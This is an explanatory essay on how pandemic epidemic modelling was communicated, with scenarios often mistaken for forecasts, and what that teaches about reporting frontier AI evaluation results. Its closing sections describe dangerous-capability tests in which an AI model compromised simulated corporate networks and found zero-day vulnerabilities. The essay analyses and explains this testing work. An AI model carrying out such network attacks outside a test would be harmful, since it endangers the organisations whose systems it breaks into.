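# What pandemic-era epidemic modelling teaches about communicating AI evaluation uncertainty

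## What epidemic models and AI evaluations produce, and who receives the results

An epidemic model is a mathematical description of how an infection spreads through a population. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments in many countries used such models to estimate how fast the virus was spreading, how many hospital beds they would need and what a lockdown might achieve. A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of what one of the most capable AI models can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Companies and governments use these tests to judge whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In both fields, a small technical group produces results that ministers, officials, journalists and the public must interpret. During the pandemic, results often reached these audiences without the conditions and uncertainty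 attached to them.

An epidemic model describes a process unfolding in the world, whereas an AI evaluation measures how a particular model performs on particular tasks with particular tools. Inferring real-world harm from an evaluation result requires further argument about who would misuse the model, what else they would need and what would stop them. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged this in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, writing that it could not translate evaluation results into assessments of risk without "detailed and rigorous risk modelling".

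### What goes into an epidemic model and what comes out

Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues explain in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (2021) that infectious disease modellers usually model how infection is transmitted, rather than fitting a curve to past cases and extending it. A common design divides the population into compartments (susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, recovered) and sets the rates at which people move between them. The inputs include counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, census data on households, and surveys of how many people each person meets. Where data are missing, the modeller has to assume a value. Early in 2020, some UK groups borrowed values from the earlier SARS virus, and one reworked a model of influenza. Transmission models produce curves of infections, admissions and deaths over time,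 and a few summary numbers.

The best known of these is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes R in the classic compartment model as the product of the chance of transmission per contact, the number of contacts and the time for which a person stays infectious. Suppose the chance is 5%, people have six contacts a day and they stay infectious for four days. R is then 1.2, and 100 infections lead to 120, then 144. If everyone halves their contacts, R drops to 0.6, and 100 infections lead to 60, then 36.

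Brooks-Pollock and colleagues work through the effect of relaxing the rules over Christmas, a question UK ministers faced in late 2020. While few people are immune, the number infected after *t* days is roughly the starting number multiplied by exp(γ(R − 1)*t*), where γ is the rate at which infected people recover. They took R to be 2 with no social distancing and 0.8 under lockdown. Each relaxed day then adds γ to the exponent and each lockdown day subtracts 0.2γ, so it takes five days of lockdown to offset one day of relaxation. This result depends on the two assumed values of R. If R were 1.5 during the relaxation, two and a half days of lockdown would be enough.

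Model outputs also differ in the question they answer. Ray (2021), in *Predictive Modeling to Support Public Health*, a talk for American public health officials, separated three tasks:

- A nowcast estimates the state of the epidemic now or in the recent past, which nobody can see directly because reports arrive late. Example: R in the UK is currently between 1.1 and 1.3.
- A forecast states what is expected to happen, taking everything into account. Example: how many COVID-19 deaths Ohio will report next week.
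- A scenario projection states what would happen if specified assumptions held, with no claim that they will. Example: how many people English hospitals would admit each day if new restrictions cut R to 0.6 on 2 November and held it there.

That last example comes from SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections and Scenarios* (2020), which set it beside a second curve that continued current trends for six weeks. The second curve was also a scenario projection, because it assumed that neither policy nor behaviour would change, but on a chart it looks just like a forecast.

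### How one estimate reached Downing Street

SPI-M-O, the operational arm of the UK's pandemic modelling group, had grown to around 50 modellers by 2021, most of them university academics, and met at least weekly. A secretariat of civil servants turned policy questions into questions a model could answer, and turned the answers into advice. SPI-M-O reported to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired SAGE. SAGE's own secretariat turned its advice into briefs for ministers, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, and Vallance spoke for SAGE at COBR, the committee that directs the government's emergency response.

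*Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), a report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, found that the established line of advice from SAGE to COBR lapsed after the first few months. From March to May 2020 scientific advice still went directly into meetings at 10 Downing Street, but Vallance told the inquiry that it was "less clear how science advice was feeding into" the new ministerial groups. A simpler set of committees replaced those groups in May.

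On 28 October 2020, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) combined six models to estimate that England had between 50,000 and 63,000 new infections a day. It said the figure was slightly lower than the previous week's only because the groups had refined their models. It also cautioned that the estimates could not fully reflect the past two to three weeks, because people reach hospital some time after infection.

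SAGE met the next day. Its minutes, *Sixty-fourth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2020), repeat the range and keep both warnings in some form. Officials from No. 10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury attended as observers. According to Hallett, observers could ask questions but not join the debate, and had to take the advice back to their own departments. SPI-M-O had described a different result, the five-days-for-one estimate for Christmas, as "very preliminary work" from one group, but the minutes present it as what "one model suggests", without calling it preliminary. The minutes were not public until 27 November.

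The range appeared on television on Saturday 31 October. The *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) listed it in a table with two other estimates of daily infections in England: 38,500 to 79,200 from the Office for National Statistics infection survey, and 86,300 to 105,800 from REACT-1, another large swab-testing study. The table gave the date on which each study's data ended, but not SPI-M-O's warning about the missing weeks. Johnson (2020), in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, then said that no responsible leader could "ignore the message of those figures", and told people in England to stay at home from the following Thursday until the start of December. He did not mention the infection estimate, but he did cite a model result that there could be several thousand deaths a day, which matched a slide of winter scenarios. Vallance later had to explain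 the projections again, to MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee.

The range went from the modellers to the screen in three days with its numbers unchanged, but it lost some of the accompanying text along the way.

### The American route

The US arrangement was more open and more mechanical. In April 2020 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes how teams sent the hub forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths for counties, states and the whole country, which anyone could download. More than 50 groups took part. The hub passed their forecasts to the CDC, which drew on them for its official communications, according to *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub’s case prediction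 models*.

The hub also published an ensemble, which combined the teams' outputs. Each team submitted a set of values, from a low figure that the outcome would very probably exceed to a high one that it very probably would not. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* explains that the hub took the median across the teams at each probability level, so no committee had to agree on the result. The UK also combined estimates statistically, but Manley and colleagues describe how, from 2021, modellers met weekly to discuss each group's estimate of R and could exclude a model if it contained a clear error or behaved in a way that made no epidemiological sense. They gave the remaining models equal weight and rounded the combined range outwards to one decimal place.

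The UK and the US disagreed about what modelling is for. *Chapter 5* of the technical report that the UK's chief medical officers wrote for their successors states that "Modelling is not forecasting". The American hub asked its teams for forecasts and scored them against what happened. Many of the models in both countries were of the same type, so the dispute is less about mathematics than about what a government should ask of its modellers. The British position was not entirely consistent, since SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (2020) referred readers to a paper called "Combining COVID-19 model forecast intervals" for the method behind its projections.

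### What a range covers

Almost all of these results came as ranges, and a range can mean several things. A confidence interval is a range for a quantity that already has a true value, such as the share of people in England who had the virus in a given week. REACT-1 estimated that share at 1.28% in late October 2020, with a range of 1.15% to 1.41%. The range accounts for sampling variation, since another random sample would have given a slightly different estimate. Statisticians compute a confidence interval by a method that, over repeated sampling, would capture the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%.

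A prediction interval concerns something that has not happened yet, so it must also allow for the unpredictability of the event. It is easier to check, because anyone with a record of the forecasts and outcomes can count how often the intervals contained the outcome. Across many forecasts, as Ray puts it, a 95% prediction interval should do so about 95% of the time.

Neither interval includes structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model or test has the right form. In the press conference table of 31 October, for example, the top of SPI-M-O's range was 23,300 infections a day below the bottom of REACT-1's. The two ranges cannot both have contained the true number, but a viewer who saw only one would not have known there was a problem. A likely reason for the gap is that REACT-1 swabbed people directly, while SPI-M-O's models inferred infections partly from hospital admissions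 and deaths. Timing does not explain it, because SPI-M-O's data ran two days later in a growing epidemic, which should have raised its estimate.

### What an AI evaluation measures

The simplest AI evaluation result is a benchmark score, which is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model gets right. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real software problems taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, and those tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the whole pool runs from about 61% to 79%.

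METR, a research non-profit in California that tests frontier models, developed the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model's predicted success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours.

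Dangerous-capability tests measure more directly whether a model could contribute to serious harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three common approaches. Comparison takes the fewest resources. The developer infers that a new model is acceptable if it consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than an older model the developer has already judged safe to release. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can give a novice a skill, such as practical laboratory work, whose absence experts think holds attackers back. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds.

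These approaches differ in how much further argument is needed to get from the result to a conclusion about risk. The bottleneck test depends on experts having identified the right bottleneck. The simulation does not need that assumption, but it costs far more and still depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real thing. The AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and it also doubted that testers were reaching the limit of what a model can do. Testers can raise a model's performance with better prompts, extra software tools or further training, an effort called elicitation. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the highest performance a determined user might reach.

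An evaluation result is closest to a nowcast among the three epidemic outputs, because it estimates something about the present. It becomes part of a scenario projection when somebody adds assumptions about attackers and safeguards, and part of a forecast when somebody extrapolates a trend in time horizons to next year.

### Who runs the tests and who hears about them

Developers do most of the testing. Several, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have published safety frameworks that name certain capabilities and commit the company to decisions about safeguards or release if a model is found to have them. The results therefore go first to people inside the company. The public version usually appears in a system card, which the developer releases with a new model to describe its tests, results and safeguards.

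Outside organisations also test models. METR examines some models in cooperation with their developers and publishes reports. The AI Security Institute, which the UK government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, tests models before and after release. Its early plan had three tiers. Automated tests would produce a report in one to two weeks, and closer manual work would follow if they showed something worrying. The most serious cases would get expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour and trials with human participants, which could take several more weeks. The institute did not offer safety certificates, because it thought the science was too young to support confident assurances. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, also began as a safety institute.

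From there the results spread by several routes. The government institutes can brief officials privately as well as publish. Legislators question company executives and researchers at hearings. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence for governments. Journalists draw on all of these, and often start with the system card because it comes out on the day of the release. None of these routes quite does what SPI-M-O and SAGE did together, which was to gather competing estimates every week, argue over them and give ministers one agreed range. The first account of a new model's dangers normally comes from the company selling it, sometimes with details withheld for security, whereas the academics on SPI-M-O had no product to launch.

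## Pandemic scenarios taken for forecasts

SPI-M-O gave its results to the people deciding whether to close pubs and schools, and the number of deaths depended partly on their decisions. The modellers therefore worked mostly with scenario projections. Ministers and journalists often treated these as forecasts, and the modellers' own wording sometimes encouraged this. When the projected deaths did not occur, it was hard to tell whether the country had prevented them or the model had been wrong.

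### Why a model should not predict the decision it informs

Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), contributed about forty reports to SPI-M-O and says that hardly any involved a forecast. In *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, he compares the modeller to someone advising a poker player who cannot decide whether to call or fold. The player needs to know what each choice would probably lead to. If the pot holds 90 chips and calling takes another 30, calling gains chips on average when the chance of winning is above 25%, because the player's 30 chips would be a quarter of the final 120. An adviser who only predicts that the player will fold hasn't helped, even if the prediction is right. And if the player folds because the odds are poor, nobody says the adviser was wrong because the loss didn't happen.

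People are used to weather forecasts, but the size of an epidemic depends on how many people stay at home, whereas the amount of rain does not depend on how many people take umbrellas. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, made this comparison in Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* (2021).

A model that includes the government's response can also become circular. If the modeller assumes that ministers will always step in before the hospitals fill up, the model will never show the hospitals filling up. Ministers who read the result may then conclude that they do not need to step in.

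John Edmunds, a modeller at LSHTM, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that in early 2020 SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. The group had in effect guessed what ministers would decide, so it had less to tell them about the option they eventually chose.

Kucharski does not object to forecasting itself. In early May 2021 he led a forecast that the Delta variant would make up most of the UK's sequenced cases by the middle of that month. The forecast depended on the variant being as transmissible as his group estimated and on the reopening going ahead as planned. But it covered only a couple of weeks, and those conditions were likely to hold for that long.

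### One virus, several death tolls

A short calculation shows how much can depend on behaviour. Let *z* be the share of the population that catches the virus over a whole epidemic. If nobody is immune at the start, each of these people exposes R others, so the average person receives R × *z* exposures. When exposures fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−R*z*). Everyone else catches the virus, which gives the final-size equation:

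*z* = 1 − exp(−R*z*)

The equation has to be solved by trial. With R at 2.4, a guess of 0.88 for *z* gives 0.879 on the right-hand side, which is close enough. In a population of 66 million, with a virus that kills 0.9% of the people who catch it, 594,000 people would die if everybody caught it. Multiplying that by *z* gives the deaths for each value of R:

| R throughout the epidemic | Share who catch the virus | Deaths |
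|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 88% | about 520,000 |
| 1.5 | 58% | about 350,000 |
| 1.2 | 31% | about 190,000 |
| Below 1 | close to zero | no large epidemic |

The virus is the same in every row. If everyone halves their contacts, R falls from 2.4 to 1.2 and deaths fall by almost two thirds. The model takes the number of contacts as an input and does not predict whether people will be frightened enough to stay at home, or for how long.

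Suppose a modeller publishes the top row, people halve their contacts in response, and 190,000 die. A critic could say that the model overestimated deaths almost threefold, although the modeller had the virus's transmissibility and fatality rate exactly right and deaths were lower because people heeded the warning.

However, a mistaken model can produce the same gap. Suppose instead that nobody changed their behaviour and the true fatality rate was 0.33%. About 190,000 people would die in this case too, so the death toll alone cannot show whether people heeded a good model's warning or the model was wrong. An antibody survey could, because it would find that 31% of people had caught the virus in the first case and 88% in the second.

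Full Fact calls it "nonsensical" to criticise modellers because the 50,000 cases a day that some of them projected for October 2020 never appeared. It argues that the projections had helped to bring about pub curfews and working from home. That is a fair reply to someone who treats the projection as a forecast, but the fact that the government acted does not establish that the curfews and home working kept cases below 50,000 a day.

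### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which contained the best-known model result of the pandemic. It assumed an R of 2.4 and a fatality rate of 0.9%, and simulated the spread of the virus through households, schools and workplaces. It estimated that if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The final-size equation, which leaves out households, schools and workplaces, gives nearly the same figure for Great Britain.

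The paper called this situation unlikely and also included others. If the country isolated people with symptoms, quarantined their households and shielded the elderly, peak hospital demand would fall by two thirds, but around 250,000 people would still die. If it also reduced everyone's contacts, deaths could stay in the tens of thousands or lower, as long as it brought the measures back whenever infections rose.

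Ministers were choosing between these two strategies, so the figure of 250,000 mattered more to them than 510,000. Imperial and LSHTM had both already given papers to SAGE on 3 March with estimates of about that size. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023), Ferguson emailed a paper on the timing of interventions to an adviser in No. 10 on 10 March and was extremely keen for the prime minister to see and understand it. Ferguson (2023) says in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that he had no meetings or discussions with ministers at any point in the pandemic.

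On the day the paper came out, the government advised people to avoid social contact, and a week later it imposed a lockdown. Two days into the lockdown, Ferguson told the Commons Science and Technology Committee that deaths in the UK were unlikely to exceed 20,000. That figure assumed the lockdown, whereas the earlier figure of 510,000 assumed no response, but some commentators took the new figure as a retreat from the old one.

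The figure of 20,000 deaths was a forecast, and it was much too optimistic. More than 40,000 people in the UK had died by the summer. Critics have spent years attacking the 510,000 figure as too pessimistic, but the situation it described never arose, so events could not contradict it.

Parts of Report 9 can be checked, although no one can observe how many people would have died if Britain had done nothing. A large antibody survey in the summer of 2020 found that about 6% of adults in England had caught the virus, and that the fatality rate among infected people outside care homes was about 0.9%. The virus was therefore roughly as deadly as Imperial had assumed, and deaths stayed far below 510,000 mainly because most people had not caught it. It is still unclear how much the lockdown reduced infections and how much people had reduced them by already staying at home, and Report 9's assumptions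 about the effect of each measure remain open to dispute.

Report 9's wording made its scenario easier to mistake for a forecast. It said that the team "would predict" the 510,000 deaths. Full Fact notes that SPI-M-O's later papers described some results as "neither forecasts nor predictions", but gave a "prediction interval" for others, which depended on the government keeping to its reopening plan. To a statistician that phrase describes the uncertainty within a scenario, but a minister could reasonably take it to mean that the scenario was a prediction.

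### The slide with 4,000 deaths a day

The slides at the Downing Street press conference of 31 October 2020 included several modelling groups' curves for daily deaths over the winter. The highest passed 4,000 a day in December. The groups had produced the curves earlier in October as drafts for a new reasonable worst case, the UK planning term for a severe but plausible scenario used to size preparations. The curves assumed no further government measures.

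Johnson kept that assumption in his speech, saying deaths could reach several thousand a day "unless we act". But he used a worst case, meant for planning how many beds and mortuary places to prepare, as a reason for a lockdown. To judge whether a lockdown is worthwhile, people need to know what would probably happen without one, and a worst case is deliberately more severe than that.

The curves were also out of date. The highest one implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the UK was recording fewer than 300. The Daily Mail reported on 2 November that the figure "had already been proved wrong when government revealed it". Its headline wrongly called the scenario a forecast, but the newspaper was right that the figure was wrong. The lockdown that began on 5 November cannot explain a gap that existed on 1 November. Deaths from the virus usually occur a few weeks after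 infection, so the regional restrictions of mid-October could not explain much of the gap either.

A separate slide showed hospital admissions over the following six weeks. The government later cut the top of the slide's range from 9,000 a day to 6,000, but the central estimate did not change.

Within days, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK Statistics Authority's regulatory arm, complained that Johnson had referred to the reasonable worst case although the model's data and assumptions "had not been shared transparently", as quoted by Full Fact. The regulator accepted that governments use many models for operational purposes, but expected them to publish the key assumptions of any model they quote in public. Without those assumptions, outsiders could see that the curve was too high but could not easily find out why.

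Deaths stayed below 500 a day on average in November before rising to around 1,300 a day in January 2021, after the more transmissible Alpha variant had spread. That was worse than the first wave's peak but far below 4,000. The Covid-19 Inquiry says that the press and some politicians then heavily criticised the SPI-M-O modellers because reality had not matched "these 'predictions'", and it treats the episode as an example of scenarios wrongly taken for forecasts. It was, but the highest curve had also failed as a scenario by the time the public saw it. Someone who handled the curve between the modellers and the public should have compared it with that week's deaths.

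### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021 the Omicron variant was spreading through the UK much faster than Delta had, and ministers had to decide whether to tighten restrictions before Christmas. England already had its "Plan B", which included masks, working from home and COVID passes for large events. On 11 December, LSHTM modellers published scenarios in which England added nothing to Plan B. The scenarios differed in how well Omicron escaped existing immunity and how well boosters worked. They ranged from about 25,000 to about 75,000 deaths between December and the end of April. All assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta.

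A week later Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, questioned Medley about this on Twitter. Nelson said that JP Morgan analysts had rerun the LSHTM scenarios with a milder virus and found that hospitals could cope without new restrictions. He asked why the modellers had not included such a case. Medley replied that including it would not inform anything, because decision-makers are generally interested in situations where they have to decide something. He added that modellers generally model what policy teams ask for. Nelson concluded that the committee was modelling bad outcomes, leaving out equally likely good ones and giving ministers no idea of the probability of either.

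England did not go beyond Plan B, and its hospital admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day, about half the previous winter's peak. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes Omicron as less severe than earlier variants and puts the number of UK deaths with COVID-19 at over 30,000 for the eight months from November 2021. England's share of those deaths in the shorter period that LSHTM modelled was at the bottom of LSHTM's range or somewhat below it.

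Many people cut back on socialising before Christmas, but the government did not tighten the rules, so it is hard to argue that heeding the warning explains the result. The more obvious explanation is that the severity assumption was wrong, though nobody knew this for certain in mid-December. Early reports from South Africa were encouraging, but many South Africans had already had COVID-19, which could have made the variant look milder than it was.

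Medley's answer makes sense if the purpose is to check whether hospitals could cope with a bad winter, since a mild variant would not test them, but it works less well for a decision about restrictions. The poker player in Kucharski's example needs to know the chance of winning as well as the size of the pot, and ministers in December 2021 faced the same kind of choice. Waiting could lead to tens of thousands of deaths if Omicron was severe, but a lockdown would do a great deal of harm for little benefit if it was mild. Ministers needed to see both cases, with at least a rough judgement of how likely each was.

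The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which had several teams project the same scenarios, used early data from South Africa to vary both the transmissibility and the severity of Omicron in its scenarios for winter 2021–22. The values that researchers later found fell within the ranges it had assumed.

### Ministers believed some scenarios too much and others too little

The Inquiry's report, published in November 2025, found that ministers "failed to grasp the distinction between model-based forecasts and scenario modelling". Whitty told the Inquiry that the modellers had neither intended nor presented their scenarios as predictions, but that people often read them that way.

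SPI-M-O had tried to prevent this. It wrote explanatory papers for ministers, and its co-chair Angela McLean gave technical briefings to journalists. From January 2021 she often attended meetings of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce to answer questions about modelling, and she arranged for two modellers to work there part-time. But the Inquiry concluded that gaps in understanding persisted throughout the pandemic.

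In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson had struggled with the concept of doubling time, the time an epidemic takes to double in size. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to follow technical material. Politicians also often asked questions far beyond the scope of any model, according to Matthew Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick. In Scotland, Andrew Morris, who chaired the government's advisory group, found that explaining uncertainty went against the normal style of advice to government, which often favours a single best prediction.

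A single best prediction would have required a model of how people react to an epidemic. Ferguson told the Inquiry that very few models include this, largely because researchers do not understand these reactions well enough to quantify them. Most hold behaviour constant unless the government intervenes. That assumption is a reason to call the results scenarios, but it is also a weakness, because people did change their behaviour without waiting for orders.

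The Inquiry recommended a short training course on modelling for ministers and officials at the start of any future emergency. That might have helped Johnson understand doubling times. It would have done less to prevent the 31 October slide, because someone who knew what a scenario was could still have shown an old one.

Early in 2020, governments made nearly the opposite mistake. In her statement on publishing the findings, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett says that all four UK governments knew the reasonable worst case, in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus and a very large number would die, but did not take the necessary steps. She calls February 2020 "a lost month".

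The final-size equation gives 80% of the population infected when R is about 2, a typical estimate for the new virus in early 2020. The worst case was therefore roughly what would happen if the virus kept spreading and nobody did anything, and for most of February the UK was doing very little.

Hallett blames the inaction partly on a misunderstanding of scenarios and partly on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. The Inquiry's summary adds that limited testing hid how far the virus had already spread. But a label such as "worst case" also makes a figure easy to dismiss, because it suggests that the outcome is remote without giving a probability. Officials can then go on treating the outcome as remote while the evidence for it grows. According to the summary, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. By then, the worst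 case was close to what could be expected without drastic action.

The two mistakes are hard to correct together because a warning that reduces one can worsen the other. A more prominent warning that the chart was "not a prediction" might have led viewers in October to discount the 4,000 deaths a day, but the same warning in February would have given ministers another reason to wait. Both groups needed to know how likely the scenario's assumptions were and whether the latest data matched it.

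### Can a scenario be wrong?

Critics of the modellers also object that calling a figure a scenario makes it hard to prove wrong. A forecast of 4,000 deaths a day is wrong if 1,300 people a day die, but a modeller who called the figure a scenario can nearly always reply that some assumption did not hold. The critics' complaint is that the figure has its full effect on the public when it is published, yet nobody has to answer for it later.

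*What is the impact of modeling scenarios?*, a web page from a project evaluating COVID-19 models used in France, argues that scenarios should anticipate reality because governments act on them. It holds that overestimating is no safer than underestimating. A scenario that is too low can lead a government to do too little, but one that is too high can lead it to impose curfews and school closures without justification, and these measures do harm of their own.

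The page is right that both errors do harm, but scenarios don't all have to match what happens. A government comparing a lockdown with no lockdown needs two scenarios, and at most one of them can come true. The critics can still reasonably ask for a test that a scenario could fail, and the American hub carried one out.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton et al., 2023) examined 14 sets of projections that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. Four to nine teams contributed to each set, projecting 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Nearly every set had four scenarios, which combined two values of one uncertain factor with two values of another. For example, the scenarios might cover high and low vaccine uptake, each with a more and a less transmissible variant. The teams ran their own models on the same scenarios, and the hub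 combined the results into an ensemble.

The researchers first evaluated the scenarios' assumptions by checking whether the true value of each factor had fallen between the high and low values. Of the 19 factors with enough data, 14 stayed within that range for at least most of the period. New variants were the biggest problem. In seven of the 14 sets of scenarios, a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began.

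Next they removed the weeks for which the assumptions had clearly failed. Once an unforeseen variant made up half of national cases, they dropped every later week in that set, 20% of the weeks in all. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to what had happened with vaccines and variants, or two if they could not choose between them. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. A large error in these combinations is more likely to come from the models, because the stated assumptions were about right.

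The ensemble's 95% prediction intervals contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, and coverage was similar for hospital admissions and deaths. The intervals missed about four times as often as they should have, so the paper's summary is generous in describing coverage as "near target levels". Individual models did much worse, with typical coverage of about 40%.

The researchers also used a score that penalises a model for missing the outcome and for giving very wide intervals. On this score, the ensemble's error was 46% lower for cases and 58% lower for deaths than that of a simple rule that assumed current levels would continue. The ensemble did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, but those could use much more recent data.

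The ensemble was poor at predicting waves. When cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising, its middle projection showed them rising only 24% of the time, though those are the weeks when governments most need a warning.

The results for individual waves show why it was worth separating the assumptions from the models. In the two sets of projections made before the Delta wave, the scenarios had roughly the right transmissibility for the variant, but the ensemble still missed the timing and size of the wave and scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues suggest this happened because vaccine protection faded faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. In the first Omicron wave, the assumptions were again about right, and this time the projections followed the epidemic closely.

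This only partly answers the claim that nobody can test a scenario. The researchers chose the most realistic scenarios after the event, which could make the models look more accurate than they were. If the sorting had worked perfectly, the scenarios they kept should have scored better than those they rejected or cut short. That happened in 24 of 42 comparisons, and Howerton and colleagues accept that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. They also lacked the data to check the assumptions about restrictions and social distancing, which were central to the British arguments.

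The same approach can be applied roughly to the three British cases. Report 9's main scenario fails at the first step because it assumed people would not respond to the epidemic, and they did. Only its inputs can be checked. The LSHTM scenarios for Omicron got the policy right but the severity wrong. The highest curve of October 2020 did worst. Its assumption of no further national measures largely held until the day of the press conference, so calling it only a scenario does not excuse a figure more than three times too high.

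Ministers most wanted to know how many deaths a particular restriction would prevent, and none of this measures that. The number is the difference between two scenarios, and a country lives through only one of them. A model can therefore track the epidemic well under the policy a government chose and still be badly wrong about what would have happened under the policy it rejected. Howerton and colleagues did not try to test such differences. The Inquiry's estimate of the lives an earlier lockdown would have saved is one of them.

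## Conditional AI evaluation results taken for predictions

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. Like SPI-M-O's scenarios, this result is conditional. If someone gives the model access to a vulnerable network, tells it to attack, pays for a great deal of computing and leaves the network undefended, the model sometimes succeeds. Reported without those conditions, the result reads like a prediction that AI will soon take over company networks, which AISI did not make.

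### The conditions behind a score

Most evaluation results depend on several kinds of condition:

- Safeguards. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and they monitor how people use them. A test may leave these safeguards on or remove them.
- Tools and computing budget. Models process text in small units called tokens, and testers decide how many to pay for. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt on its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.
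- Opposition. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for doing things that would normally set off an alarm.
- The type of task. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with a clear goal and automatic marking. Real work often requires knowledge of a particular project, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good.

Planners set a reasonable worst case high on purpose, so readers know it will probably be too high. An evaluation score can err in both directions at once. If the testers used weak prompts or a small budget, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. But if the test had no defenders or safeguards, the score may overstate the harm, because a real attacker would face obstacles that the model did not.

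The assumptions needed to interpret a test depend on whether the model fails or passes it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a developer can infer safety from a failure only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the test task, and if the testers drew out the model's full ability. To infer danger from a success, the developer must assume that the remaining obstacles are small. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They say developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions.

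### What AISI and Anthropic tested

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first.

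AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two types of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines.

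AISI therefore also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

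AISI concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later, AISI published results for a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research group Epoch AI, attributes that Cooling Tower result to the version that Glasswing companies received on 7 April, and distinguishes this version from a much weaker internal one. AISI's April report therefore seems to have described a weaker model than the one those companies were already using, so anyone who treated the April scores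 as the limit of Mythos Preview's ability was wrong from the start.

### How readers took the results

The headlines about AISI's April report gave quite different impressions. Computing's was *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, although the article mentioned the controlled environment. The Decoder's, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, kept the most important condition, that the networks were weakly defended. Tom Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site Digit, began by saying that the question was still open, because AISI could not tell whether the model threatened well-defended systems.

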